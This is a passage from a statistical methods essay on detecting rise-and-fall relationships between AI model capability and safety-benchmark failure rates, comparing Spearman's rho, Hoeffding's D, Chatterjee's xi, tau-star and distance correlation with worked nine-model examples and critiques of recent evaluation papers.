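No model's behaviour changes, but an evaluator with seven models would report that failures rise with capability, one with nine would report no relationship, and one with eleven would report that failures fall as capability rises.

Trends in language models have reversed in this way. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* found reversals after extending the upper end of the model range from 280 to 540 billion parameters, with five times as much training compute. But a newly added model may differ from the others in more than capability. OpenAI reported a similar reversal for GPT-4 on one of the same tasks, and *Inverse Scaling* notes that GPT-4 may not belong to the same series as its predecessors.

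The safety evidence is less clear. When Wang and colleagues added newer models to their panel, the negative rank correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking moved towards zero, and the correlation for resisting jailbreak prompts rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Stronger models past a peak would shift both correlations in this direction. However, the 95 per cent intervals for the changes ran from −0.25 to +0.78 for blackmail and leaking and from −0.14 to +0.69 for jailbreaks, so chance could account for either. A different mix of developers does not explain the blackmail and leaking shift, because random subsets of 21 models with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17, almost the same as in the full enlarged panel.

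### Agreement between r and rho is not a check for a rise and fall

A large gap between r and rho is informative, as the compute example shows. But close agreement is no evidence against a rise and fall, because r and rho are equal on the tent curve wherever the peak is. Some researchers nevertheless treat agreement as evidence that nonlinearity isn't a problem. The measures can also agree on more complicated curves. If failures rise, fall and rise again in straight lines that each span the full height of the scale and contain a third of the panel, then r, rho and tau are all 0.11.

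Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the comparison as a check of this kind in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They wanted to predict how well a base model, which has only learned to continue text, would perform after its developer trained it to follow instructions. Their predictor was how often the base model gave a higher probability to the better of two answers. They compared this rate with the finished models' performance in four domains, using sixteen base models.

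| Domain | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Medical advice | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Creative writing | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Law and finance | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Li and colleagues draw two conclusions from the similarity between r and rho. The first, that the positive correlation doesn't depend on assuming a straight line, is sound. The second is that the data "does not contain severe non-linear patterns or influential outliers" of the sort that would inflate r while suppressing rank-based measures. This is defensible because such patterns would make r and rho differ, but similar values don't rule out nonlinearity in general. A tent curve that peaks at about 0.81, with the best three of the sixteen base models past the peak, would also give 0.62 or 0.63 on both measures. Nothing suggests that the creative-writing data look like this, and their published scatter plots are a much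 better way to check.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) makes a similar inference about seven language models that scored the same texts for several qualities. Pearson and Spearman correlations were broadly similar, which the paper takes as a sign that the main patterns are "not driven by nonlinearities or outliers". This inference is reasonable for sentiment, where the average rank correlation between two models was 0.85. It is weaker for the specificity of the texts, where the average was 0.23, because with a correlation that low, the relationship could still change direction.

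Nonmonotone relationships between raters are plausible. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compares how language models and people rate teaching, warns that they can arise when two raters agree on very good and very bad lessons but diverge on those in between.

### When rho is the right measure

Rho is a good choice for checking whether two scores put models in the same order. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which estimates 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models, uses it mainly to see whether a model that ranks high on one ability also ranks high on others. The paper also cites rho's robustness to outliers and to "monotonic nonlinearities". The word "monotonic" correctly limits the claim to relationships that only rise or only fall.

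Li and colleagues also have a ranking question, since a developer would use their score to choose which base model to train further. Even for this question, tau would be easier to interpret than rho. If the scores roughly follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a rho of 0.63 means that the two rankings agree on about 72 per cent of pairs of models. That is useful for narrowing down a list, but it is not the "strong statistical evidence" about any given pair that Li and colleagues claim.

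Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer could use one safety benchmark in place of another when choosing a model. Among the 18 models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst for recognising harmless agent behaviour. These two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated, so a developer who swapped one for the other would get a very different ranking. This would still be true if one score rose and then fell as the other increased, a pattern the correlation could miss.

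Rho can also show whether a safety benchmark ranks models in the same order as a capability score. The 2024 *Safetywashing* audit, covered in a later section, used Spearman correlations this way. A value near zero means that the two orders have little in common. They also have little in common in the nine-model example, even though capability there almost determines the failure rate.

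## Which rank-based measures can detect a rise and fall?

Hoeffding's D and Chatterjee's xi (ξ) can both detect a balanced rise and fall, although they use only ranks, as Spearman's rho does. D squares the opposite contributions that cancel out in rho, so they add up. Xi depends on how much the failure rate changes from one model to the next, in either direction. Both are well above zero on the tent curve, but only xi is statistically significant in the nine-model example.

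### How Hoeffding's D works

Hoeffding (1948), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Independence*, built a test from the definition of independence. If capability and failure rate are independent, then for any threshold on each, the share of models at or below both thresholds equals the share at or below the first times the share at or below the second. Hoeffding's D measures how far the observed shares depart from this rule.

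In the nine-model example, the third model has a capability score of 30 and a failure rate of 60 per cent. If these scores are the thresholds, three of the nine models are at or below the capability threshold and six are at or below the failure-rate threshold. Under independence, the share at or below both would be 3/9 × 6/9 = 2/9. The actual share is 3/9, a gap of +1/9. At the seventh model's scores, capability 70 and failure rate 50 per cent, the share would be 35/81 under independence but is actually 27/81, a gap of −8/81.

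D is the average of the squared gap, with the thresholds placed at each model's own scores in turn:

D = average of [F(x, y) − F_X(x) F_Y(y)]²

Here F(x, y) is the share of models at or below both thresholds, and F_X(x) and F_Y(y) are the shares at or below each threshold separately. Rho uses the same gaps without squaring them. For continuous scores, it equals twelve times their average over all pairs of thresholds.

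On the tent curve, the gap at a model with capability x on the rising side is x(1 − 2x). The model at the same height on the falling side has a gap of the same size with a minus sign. The average gap is therefore zero, but the average squared gap is

D = 2 ∫₀^½ x²(1 − 2x)² dx = 1/120

The largest possible value of D is 1/30, which it reaches for any unbroken rise or fall (Even-Zohar 2020, *independence*). Software often multiplies D by 30 to make the maximum 1, as in SAS's *The CORR Procedure*. A reported D of 0.03 therefore means almost perfect dependence on the original scale but almost no dependence on the rescaled one. From here on, D is given on the scale with a maximum of 1, where the tent curve has a D of 1/4.

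If a share c of the models comes before the peak, the same calculation gives D = c³ + (1 − c)³, or ¼ + ¾ρ². D is lowest, at ¼, when the peak is in the middle and ρ is zero. Any smooth symmetrical hump, including the c(1 − c) curve from the ability-times-willingness account, has the same D as the straight-sided tent because it puts the models in the same order.

Hoeffding proved that if the two scores have a continuous joint density, D is zero only when they are independent. A continuous joint density means that the points spread over an area instead of lying along a line. The noise-free tent curve is a line, so the theorem doesn't cover it and the direct calculation is needed. The theorem would normally apply if the failure rates had continuous noise.

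### D in the nine-model example

For a real panel, each model divides the others into four groups according to whether they are weaker or stronger and whether they fail more or less often. Let a be the number of weaker models that fail more often, b the stronger models that fail more often, c the weaker models that fail less often and d the stronger models that fail less often. The sample formula, which Even-Zohar restates from Hoeffding, is then

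D = 30 Σ [a(a − 1)d(d − 1) + b(b − 1)c(c − 1) − 2abcd] / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)]

| Capability | Failure rate (%) | a | b | c | d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 50 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
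| 80 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 48 and the denominator is 15,120, so D = 30 × 48 / 15,120 = 2/21, or about 0.095.

Under independence, D averages zero and has a variance of 2(n² + 5n − 32) / [9n(n − 1)(n − 3)(n − 4)], which for nine models gives a standard deviation of 0.098. The observed value is about one standard deviation above zero, which is not significant. The small irregularities in the example don't explain the weak result, because nine models with the perfectly regular failure ranks 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 also give 2/21. With so few models, most of the terms are zero.

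Sample values of D can be negative, down to −0.5 when there are no ties, because the formula subtracts the amount expected by chance. A small negative D therefore has no special meaning. The usual p-values come from a large-sample approximation, and SAS refers users with fewer than ten observations to exact tables. A permutation test can replace these tables for any panel.

### Ties, and two relatives of D

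Ties can make D miss a dependence completely. Suppose half of a large panel consists of equally weak models that always fail, and the other half of equally strong models that never fail. Capability determines the failure rate, but D is exactly 0. Half the panel is at or below the weak models' capability, all of it is at or below their failure rate, and half is at or below both. Independence would also give half, since 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The proportions match in the same way at the strong models' scores. If the evaluator uses safety scores instead of failure rates, D is 0.94.

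SAS reduces the problem by counting a model tied on one score as half a model and a model tied on both as a quarter. In a large panel of this kind, D is then about 0.12 whichever score the evaluator plots. That is no longer zero but still very low for a perfect relationship.

D can also miss dependence between continuous scores, though only in contrived cases. In an example by Yanagimoto that Even-Zohar describes, points start out spread evenly over a square. All the points inside one parallelogram then move vertically onto two of its edges. The two scores are now dependent, but D misses this because it measures gaps only where there are points, and all the gaps lie in the emptied area.

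Blum, Kiefer and Rosenblatt's R fixes both faults. It averages the squared gap over every pairing of one model's capability with another model's failure rate, including combinations that no model has. In the panel of weak and strong models, one such combination is low capability with a low failure rate. If capability and failure rate were independent, a quarter of the models would have this combination, but none do. For any distribution, R is zero only if the two are independent.

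*A consistent test of independence based on a sign covariance* (2010) introduced a simpler related measure, τ* (tau-star), which extends Kendall's tau from pairs of models to sets of four. It splits each set into the two weaker and the two stronger models. The set is concordant if both stronger models fail more often than both weaker ones, or both fail less often. Without ties, a third of all sets are concordant if capability and failure rate are independent, and all sets are concordant if failures only rise or only fall with capability. If Π is the share of concordant sets, then τ* = Π − 1/3.

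On the tent curve, half of all sets of four points are concordant, so τ* is 1/6, a quarter of its maximum of 2/3. R is also a quarter of its maximum, so neither is more sensitive than D to the ideal curve. In the nine-model example, 46 of the 126 sets are concordant, compared with the 42 expected by chance. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, τ* is 0.05 and R is −0.02, both below D's 0.095.

The three measures tend to agree because, without ties, τ* is a weighted sum of the other two: τ* = 12D + 24R, with D and R on their original scales. This equation can fail when there are ties, and for years it remained a conjecture that τ* is zero only under independence for every possible distribution. Bergsma and Dassios (2026), in *Bergsma–Dassios sign covariance with ties*, proved it by replacing D and R with versions that account for ties. A permutation test based on τ* will therefore eventually detect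 any fixed dependence as the panel grows, however many ties there are. This makes τ* a safer choice than D for failure rates with many zeros.

### Chatterjee's xi, step by step

*A New Coefficient of Correlation* (Chatterjee, 2019) introduced a measure that can be used to check whether models with similar capability have similar failure rates. They should if capability determines the failure rate through a reasonably smooth curve, whether the curve is rising or falling at that point. If the scores are unrelated, the failure rate should jump around from one model to the next when the models are ordered by capability.

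To calculate xi for a panel without ties:

1. Put the models in order of capability.
2. Replace each failure rate with its rank.
3. Add up the sizes of the jumps in rank between neighbouring models, ignoring their direction.
4. Calculate ξ = 1 − 3 × (sum of jumps) / (n² − 1).

In a random order, the jumps add up to (n² − 1)/3 on average, so step 4 gives zero on average under independence.

The failure ranks in the nine-model example are 1, 4, 6, 7, 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2. The jumps are 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 15, well below the 26.7 expected by chance. Xi is therefore 1 − 45/80 = 0.4375.

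That is higher than it seems, because the maximum for a small panel is below 1. Even an unbroken rise has n − 1 jumps of one rank each, which limits xi to (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.7 for nine models. *On the extensions of the Chatterjee-Spearman test* (Zhang, 2024) gives an exact formula for the standard deviation of xi under independence. For nine models it is 0.178, so the observed value is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

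With only nine models, the p-value can be computed exactly. Of the 362,880 possible orders of the failure rates, 3,248 have jumps that add up to 15 or less, so the permutation p-value is 0.009. A normal approximation gives about 0.007. Chatterjee's large-sample formula, which uses a variance of 2/(5n), gives 0.019, which is too cautious because the formula overstates the chance variation in such a small panel.

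The example's irregular spacing doesn't affect xi. When failures rise to a peak and then fall, both without interruption, the jumps add up to 2n minus the failure ranks of the weakest and strongest models. Those two ranks add up to at least 3, so xi is at least 0.4375 for every unbroken rise and fall among nine models. The same minimum applies to an unbroken fall and rise.

Xi is much less robust to small interruptions in the pattern. Suppose the models at capability 20 and 30 swap places because one of them scored too high by chance on the benchmark. The jumps then add up to 19 and xi drops to 0.29, about 1.6 standard deviations above zero and just short of the usual one-sided threshold. D also falls, from 0.095 to 0.040. When models have similar capability scores, evaluators should therefore check whether the result holds if those models are reordered within the scores' margin of error.

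Ties need some care. If models tie on capability, the analyst orders them at random, and can average xi over many such orderings. If they tie on failure rate, the formula becomes

ξ = 1 − n × (sum of jumps) / [2 Σ lᵢ(n − lᵢ)]

where each rank is now the number of models with the same or a lower failure rate, and lᵢ is the number with the same or a higher one. The variance under independence also changes. For a failure rate with only two equally common values, it is 1/n in large panels instead of 2/(5n). A permutation test takes care of this automatically.

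### What xi measures, and why its direction matters

As the panel grows, xi approaches a population value. For any failure-rate threshold, capability explains some share of the variation in whether models are above it. The population xi is a weighted average of that share over all thresholds, with more weight on thresholds that divide the panel more evenly. It is 0 only if capability and failure rate are independent, and 1 only if capability determines the failure rate exactly. These properties hold for every distribution in which the failure rate varies, unlike Hoeffding's result for D.

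Xi is asymmetric by design. On the tent curve, capability determines the failure rate, so xi from capability to failure rate is 1. In the other direction, xi is 1/4, because each failure rate below the peak occurs at two capability levels, one on each side of the peak. The table compares the measures for other peak positions.

| Models before the peak | ρ | D | ξ, capability to failure | ξ, failure to capability |
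|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast is even sharper in the nine-model example. When the models are ordered by failure rate, their capability ranks are 1, 9, 8, 2, 7, 3, 4, 6 and 5. The jumps between consecutive ranks add up to 28, so xi is 1 − 84/80 = −0.05. An evaluator who entered the two columns in the wrong order would conclude there was no relationship.

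Chatterjee found an extreme case of this asymmetry in Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of 700 sweet peas. Xi from the size of the mother's peas to the daughter's was about 0.11, but from daughter to mother it was about 0.92. Each daughter size in the data occurs with only one mother size, probably because of a quirk in how the measurements were collected or recorded. One can make xi symmetric by taking the larger of its two values, but the question here has a natural direction, from capability to failure rate. Calculating the reverse as well would mainly make a high value more likely to occur by chance.

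Xi is 1 on the ideal curves whether they rise steadily, have one hump or have several, so a high xi alone does not show that failures rise and then fall. Identifying the shape requires a scatter plot. Rho can also help, because a balanced rise and fall would produce a high xi and a rho near zero.

Both measures can also detect opposite trends in subgroups, though less easily. Suppose two developers each have models spread evenly over the capability scale. One developer's failure rates rise linearly with capability, and the other's fall linearly over the same range. Rho is 0, D is 1/16 and xi is 1/4. Xi is no longer 1 because the failure rate depends on the developer as well as on capability.

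Xi can be near zero despite a clear trend if the values alternate between high and low. Zhang constructed a ranking of 100 points in which the first 80 alternate between a low and a high band, both rising slowly, and the last 20 rise steadily. Rho is 0.75 but xi is only 0.06. A panel would look much like this if models from a careful and a careless developer alternated along the capability scale.

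### The dispute over xi's power

Chatterjee acknowledged that xi has less power than several other tests when the relationship is smooth and doesn't oscillate. He considered this a concern only when samples are small, as they are in model panels.

Chatterjee's main example used the activity of 4,381 yeast genes at 23 points in time, a sample size close to that of many evaluation reports. The aim was to find genes whose activity varied over the cell cycle. After a correction for the number of genes tested, xi identified 586. Four competing tests, including distance correlation, had all missed 215 of these, and the ones Chatterjee plotted clearly oscillated. Genes that xi missed but another test found had slight trends or a changing spread. A single rise and fall changes direction fewer times than those oscillations, so the yeast result may overstate how well xi would do on safety data.

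Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, showed that the weakness persists in large samples if the dependence is faint. Any sound test would eventually detect a dependence of fixed strength, so they studied "local alternatives", in which the dependence weakens in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Under these conditions, the power of the xi test falls to 5 per cent, its false-alarm rate, but tests based on D, R and τ* can reach any desired power if the constant in front of 1/√n is large enough. Xi is therefore "rate sub-optimal", and Shi and colleagues recommend the older measures for testing independence.

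Their theorem covers two standard families of dependence, but they explain that the argument extends to failure rates that follow a faint curve plus noise, for almost any curve, including one that rises and falls.

D can detect fainter curves than xi because its chance variation shrinks faster as the number of models, n, grows. For a faint curve of height h, the population values of D and xi are both roughly proportional to h². Under independence, the scatter of D shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but that of xi shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. D can therefore detect curves with a height of around 1/√n, while xi needs a height of around 1/n^¼. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Lin and Han, 2021) cites this limit for xi from earlier work. In large samples, detecting a curve half as high takes about four times as many models with D and sixteen times as many with xi.

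This rate matters less when the curve is strong and the panel is small. The next table gives both measures for a regular, noise-free rise and fall, along with each measure's standard deviation under independence.

| Models | D | SD of D | ξ | SD of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.44 | 0.178 |
| 15 | 0.161 | 0.046 | 0.64 | 0.148 |
| 21 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.73 | 0.129 |
| 39 | 0.217 | 0.014 | 0.85 | 0.098 |

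With nine models, xi is 2.5 standard deviations above zero and D is only 1.0 above. With fifteen, xi is at 4.3 and D at 3.5. With 21, D is ahead, at 6.3 to xi's 5.7, and with 39 it is far ahead. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence from D, because D's distribution under independence has a long upper tail, so a given number of standard deviations is weaker evidence for D than for xi. But D overtaking xi as the panel grows fits the theory. D gains its advantage because its chance variation falls faster, and a panel of nine is too small for D to benefit from this.

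Simulations by Shi and colleagues suggest the same, although their smallest sample had 500 points. On a W-shaped curve that grew fainter as the sample grew, xi did slightly better than D at 500 points and much worse at 10,000. A later section covers simulations of how the measures compare on noisy panels of ten to forty models.

### Attempts to strengthen xi

Lin and Han changed xi so that it compares each model with several of the next more capable models instead of one. If the number of neighbours grows almost as fast as the number of models in the panel, the new version can detect dependence nearly as weak as the best tests can. They proved this for a correlated bivariate normal distribution, where the dependence is a steady trend.

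Extra neighbours have a drawback in a small panel, because they can lower the coefficient for a rise and fall. In the nine-model example, Lin and Han's formula gives 0.40 with one neighbour, 0.18 with two and 0.04 with three. The first figure differs slightly from 0.4375 because the formula treats the end of the panel differently. Three neighbours span a third of the capability range, so many comparisons are between models on opposite sides of the peak or far apart on the same side. Lin and Han's proof that their coefficient still measures the same quantity requires the neighbours to become a vanishing share of the panel as it grows, and with nine models even one neighbour is not a small share.

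Zhang instead combined xi with rho by taking the larger of |ρ| and 1.58ξ. The factor √(5/2) ≈ 1.58 gives ρ and the scaled ξ the same spread in large samples when the variables are independent. Rho detects steady trends, and xi detects curves that change direction. In the yeast data, the combined test selected 734 genes, compared with 619 and 385 for its two components used alone.

For the nine-model example, the combined statistic is 1.58 × 0.4375 = 0.69, since rho contributes nothing. Zhang's large-sample formula gives a p-value of 0.056, compared with 0.019 from the corresponding formula for xi alone. The combined p-value is higher because the test also checks for a steady trend. Zhang advises using a permutation test below about 30 observations, because the formula tends to give p-values that are too high.

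The later Chatterjee–Kendall test replaces rho with Kendall's tau and includes xi in both directions. In Zhang's simulations it generally did as well as or slightly better than the version with rho, especially in small samples. On the yeast data it selected 897 genes. Zhang leaves open whether the combined tests have the weakness that Shi and colleagues found in xi. They probably do for a faint and perfectly balanced rise and fall, because rho and tau are zero there and only xi could detect it.

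## Does distance correlation detect it?

Distance correlation detects a balanced rise and fall in a large panel, but its usual estimate is misleading in a small one. On the tent curve, where r and rho are 0, the population distance correlation is exactly 0.5. In the nine-model example, the usual estimate is 0.563, but shuffling the failure rates among the models typically gives 0.544, so the estimate is only weak evidence of a relationship.

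### How it works

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced the measure in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*. It looks at pairs of models and compares how far apart they are in capability with how far apart they are in failure rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair of models k and l, take the size of the difference in capability, a, and in failure rate, b. Include each model's distance to itself, which is 0.
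2. "Double-centre" the distances. From each one, subtract the average distance of model k to the whole panel and that of model l, then add the average of all the distances.
3. Multiply the two centred distances for each pair and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance.
4. Rescale this so that it lies between 0 and 1, and take the square root.

With A and B for the centred distances, steps 2 to 4 are

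Aₖₗ = aₖₗ − āₖ − āₗ + ā

dCov²(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ AₖₗBₖₗ

dCor = √[ dCov²(X, Y) / √( dCov²(X, X) · dCov²(Y, Y) ) ]

A centred distance is positive if two models are further apart than expected from their average distances, and negative if they are closer. Centring is essential because the ordinary covariance of the raw distances can be zero even when two scores are dependent.

The table shows four of the 81 products in the nine-model example. Distances are in units of ten points, which does not affect the final value.

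| Capabilities compared | a | A | b | B | Product AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 1 | −3.26 | 3 | −0.37 | +1.21 |
| 10 and 50 | 4 | +0.74 | 8 | +2.96 | +2.19 |
| 10 and 90 | 8 | +2.96 | 1 | −3.26 | −9.66 |
| 10 and itself | 0 | −5.04 | 0 | −5.04 | +25.37 |

The weakest and strongest models are the furthest apart in capability, but their failure rates are almost the same, so the product for this pair is strongly negative. Pairs like this lower the distance correlation of a rise and fall. The product in the last row is large and positive because every model is at distance 0 from itself on both scores. This product is the main cause of the small-panel problem described below.

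### Why it is zero only under independence

Székely and colleagues define the population value with characteristic functions, which describe a whole probability distribution as a set of averaged waves. Distance covariance measures how far the joint characteristic function of the two scores is from the product of their separate ones. The joint function equals that product everywhere only if the scores are independent.

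When each model has just one capability score and one failure rate, the definition reduces to a simpler formula:

dCov² = 4 ∫∫ [F(x, y) − F_X(x) F_Y(y)]² dx dy

The expression in brackets is the same gap between observed and expected shares that Hoeffding's D uses. D averages the squared gap only at the positions of the models. Distance covariance adds up the squared gap over the whole plot, including areas with no models, so it also counts any gap there. In the earlier example, where equally weak models always fail and equally strong models never do, D could be 0, but distance correlation is 1.

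Squaring the gap also removes its sign, so distance correlation is the same for failure rates as for safety scores and doesn't indicate whether the relationship is rising or falling. Tjøstheim and colleagues point out that this is true of nearly all measures that come from tests of independence, because they are built on a distance, which is never negative. Distance correlation doesn't show the shape of a relationship either. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation* (2017) includes an example with two subgroups, one with a positive correlation and one with a negative correlation, where Pearson's r is close to 0 and distance correlation is substantially larger. Distance correlation is 0.25 for the two developers with exactly opposite trends in the previous section.

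Unlike xi, distance correlation is symmetric, so the order of the two columns doesn't matter. But it uses scores rather than ranks, so it depends on the scale. For the five models whose failure rate fell by ten points with every tenfold increase in training compute, it is 0.79 with raw compute and 1 with the logarithm of compute. Calculating it from ranks removes this dependence. In the nine-model example, ranks and raw scores give the same value because both sets of scores are evenly spaced.

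### Why a perfect curve scores only one half

For the population value, Székely and Rizzo (2013) restate a convenient formula in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*. It needs three averages. On the tent curve:

- For two randomly chosen models, the capability distance times the failure-rate distance averages 1/8.
- The average capability distance is 1/3 and so is the average failure-rate distance, and their product is 1/9.
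- If the failure-rate distance is instead measured to a third model, the product averages 9/80.

The squared distance covariance is the sum of the first two minus twice the last:

1/8 + 1/9 − 2 × 9/80 = 1/90

The same calculation gives 2/45 both for capability with itself and for failure rate with itself. The squared distance correlation is therefore (1/90)/(2/45) = 1/4, and the distance correlation is 1/2.

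If a share c of the models comes before the peak, the squared distance correlation is c³ + (1 − c)³, which equals D. The distance correlation is 0.53 with 60 per cent of the models before the peak, 0.66 with 75 per cent and 0.85 with 90 per cent. The smooth c(1 − c) curve from the ability-times-willingness account gives 0.49, so rounding off the peak barely changes the result.

*Different coefficients for studying dependence* (Rainio, 2022) reports a similar result from a simulation. For 1,000 points on a noise-free quadratic curve, with normally distributed x-values, the average distance correlation was 0.542. Distance correlation was higher, at 0.658, for a straight line with enough noise to reduce r to 0.706.

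Readers used to r are therefore likely to underestimate the strength of a rise-and-fall relationship from its distance correlation. If two scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a distance correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.55, which explains 30 per cent of the variation in failure rates, whereas on the tent curve capability explains all of it. No curve can reach a distance correlation of 1, because Székely and colleagues proved that a sample can only do so if its points lie on a straight line.

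### Why 0.563 means almost nothing with nine models

In the nine-model example, the products of the raw distances add up to 820, counting each pair in both directions. Shuffling the order gives an average of 800, so this sum barely distinguishes the real order from a random one.

Centring and averaging give a squared distance covariance of 7704/6561. The corresponding figure for capability with itself is 24336/6561, and it is the same for failure rate. The squared distance correlation is therefore

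7704/24336 = 0.317

and its square root is 0.563. Over all 362,880 possible orders of the failure rates, the squared value averages

7200/24336 = 0.296

with a square root of 0.544. The standard deviation of the squared value across these orders is 0.125, so the real panel is only about a sixth of a standard deviation above the average. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the distance correlation would have to be roughly 0.73.

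The perfectly regular failure ranks 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 give exactly the same value, so the irregularities in the example do not explain it.

Most of the 0.563 comes from comparing models with themselves. A distance of 0 is always shorter than expected, so the centred distance is negative for both scores and the product is positive, however the failure rates are arranged. The 81 products in the nine-model example add up to 95.1, and the nine self-comparisons account for 82.1 of that. A larger panel has many more pairs for each self-comparison, so the effect fades. When both scores are evenly spaced and have no ties, the average squared value under shuffling is

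5(n + 1) / (2n² + 7)

Its square root is 0.47 for twelve models, 0.25 for forty and 0.05 for a thousand.

Statisticians know this upward bias well. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (2025) reports that the traditional estimate tends to be too high in small samples when the true value is zero. *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (2019) describes how the bias can lead to misinterpretation when each observation consists of many measurements. A panel of AI models has only two scores per model, but the panel is small enough that the bias is still serious.

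### Correcting the bias

Székely and Rizzo removed the bias by changing how the distances are centred. Their version, U-centring, sets every self-comparison to zero and uses slightly different divisors for the rest:

Ãₖₗ = aₖₗ − (sum of row k)/(n − 2) − (sum of row l)/(n − 2) + (sum of all distances)/[(n − 1)(n − 2)]

Adding up the products and dividing by n(n − 3) instead of n² then gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance covariance. Rescaling it as before gives the bias-corrected squared distance correlation, which averages exactly zero when the failure rates are shuffled.

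For the nine models, the corrected value is 16/1344, or 0.012. Its standard deviation under shuffling is √(2/[n(n − 3)]), which is 0.19 when n = 9, so 0.012 is indistinguishable from zero.

The corrected value is on the squared scale, so it is not directly comparable with an ordinary distance correlation. The tent curve has a population value of 0.25 on this scale. The corrected value can also be negative by chance, in which case it has no real square root.

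The next table gives both versions for a regular, noise-free rise and fall in panels of different sizes. The "shuffled" column gives the square root of the average squared value over all possible orderings.

| Models | Ordinary dCor | Shuffled | Corrected dCor² | SD of corrected dCor² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.012 | 0.192 |
| 15 | 0.524 | 0.418 | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| 21 | 0.512 | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.073 |
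| 39 | 0.504 | 0.256 | 0.201 | 0.038 |

The ordinary value falls slightly as the panel grows, even though the evidence for a relationship gets much stronger. An evaluator who compared only the ordinary values would think the panel of nine showed the strongest dependence. Rainio found a similar drop for a noisy straight line, from 0.738 with ten points to 0.658 with a thousand, and notes that such values mean little unless compared with values from data without any dependence.

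A permutation test makes that comparison automatically. The bias raises both the real and the shuffled values, so the test is valid with or without the correction. The correction is useful for reporting the strength of a relationship, but it doesn't replace the test. With fifteen models, the corrected value of 0.115 is only 1.1 standard deviations above zero. Significance at the 5 per cent level requires nearly two standard deviations, because the distribution has a long upper tail. The test would therefore probably miss even a perfect rise and fall among fifteen models, while one among 21 would be barely significant.

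The rank-based measures in the previous section do better on the same noise-free panels. With fifteen models, D is 3.5 standard deviations above zero and xi is 4.3 above. D and the squared distance correlation both equal 0.25 on the tent curve, but chance variation in large panels is about three times as great for distance correlation. D does better because it measures the gaps at the models' positions, where they are larger on a noise-free curve than over the plot as a whole. This advantage shrinks when noise scatters the models away from the curve, and it disappears for a very faint relationship in a large panel. A later section compares the measures on noisy panels.

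### The link to HSIC

Machine-learning researchers often use a related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It replaces the distance between two models with a similarity, calculated by a function called a kernel, and then centres, multiplies and averages as before. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp[−(x − x′)²/2σ²], which is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that the two approaches are equivalent. With a kernel built from distances, the squared distance covariance is four times HSIC. An analyst who uses a Gaussian kernel has to choose its width, σ, which distance correlation doesn't require. If σ is much larger than the range of the scores, HSIC is almost proportional to the square of the ordinary covariance,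 so it misses a balanced rise and fall just as r does. If σ is much smaller than the gaps between models, all the models look equally different from one another and HSIC can't detect a pattern. Tjøstheim and colleagues describe an early comparison in which both tests did well and neither was decisively better.

### Distance correlation in AI evaluation papers

Two recent evaluations of language models used distance correlation because they expected relationships that might not be linear or even monotonic. Neither used it to relate capability to safety failures, and both had far more data points than a panel of models has.

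*Knowledge without Wisdom* used the bias-corrected squared distance correlation. Sixteen language models read transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and rated seven aspects of the teaching, with three prompts. Each correlation was calculated across lessons, not models. The study collected 103,148 ratings, or about 300 for each combination of model, aspect and prompt if they were evenly spread. The models' ratings depended more strongly on each other than on human experts' ratings, whether the ratings being compared were of the same aspect of a lesson or different ones.

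The correction makes little difference with about 300 lessons. If the ratings had no ties, independent raters would have an ordinary distance correlation of about 0.09, or 0.008 when squared. With the sixteen models as the data points, the ordinary distance correlation would be 0.40, so the correction would have mattered much more.

Distance correlation cannot distinguish agreement from its exact opposite, so the study switched to Kendall's tau to test whether models ranked lessons in the same order as experts did, or in the order of how much pupils learned. Its main result depended on that distinction. Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned more, and in many cases were worse.

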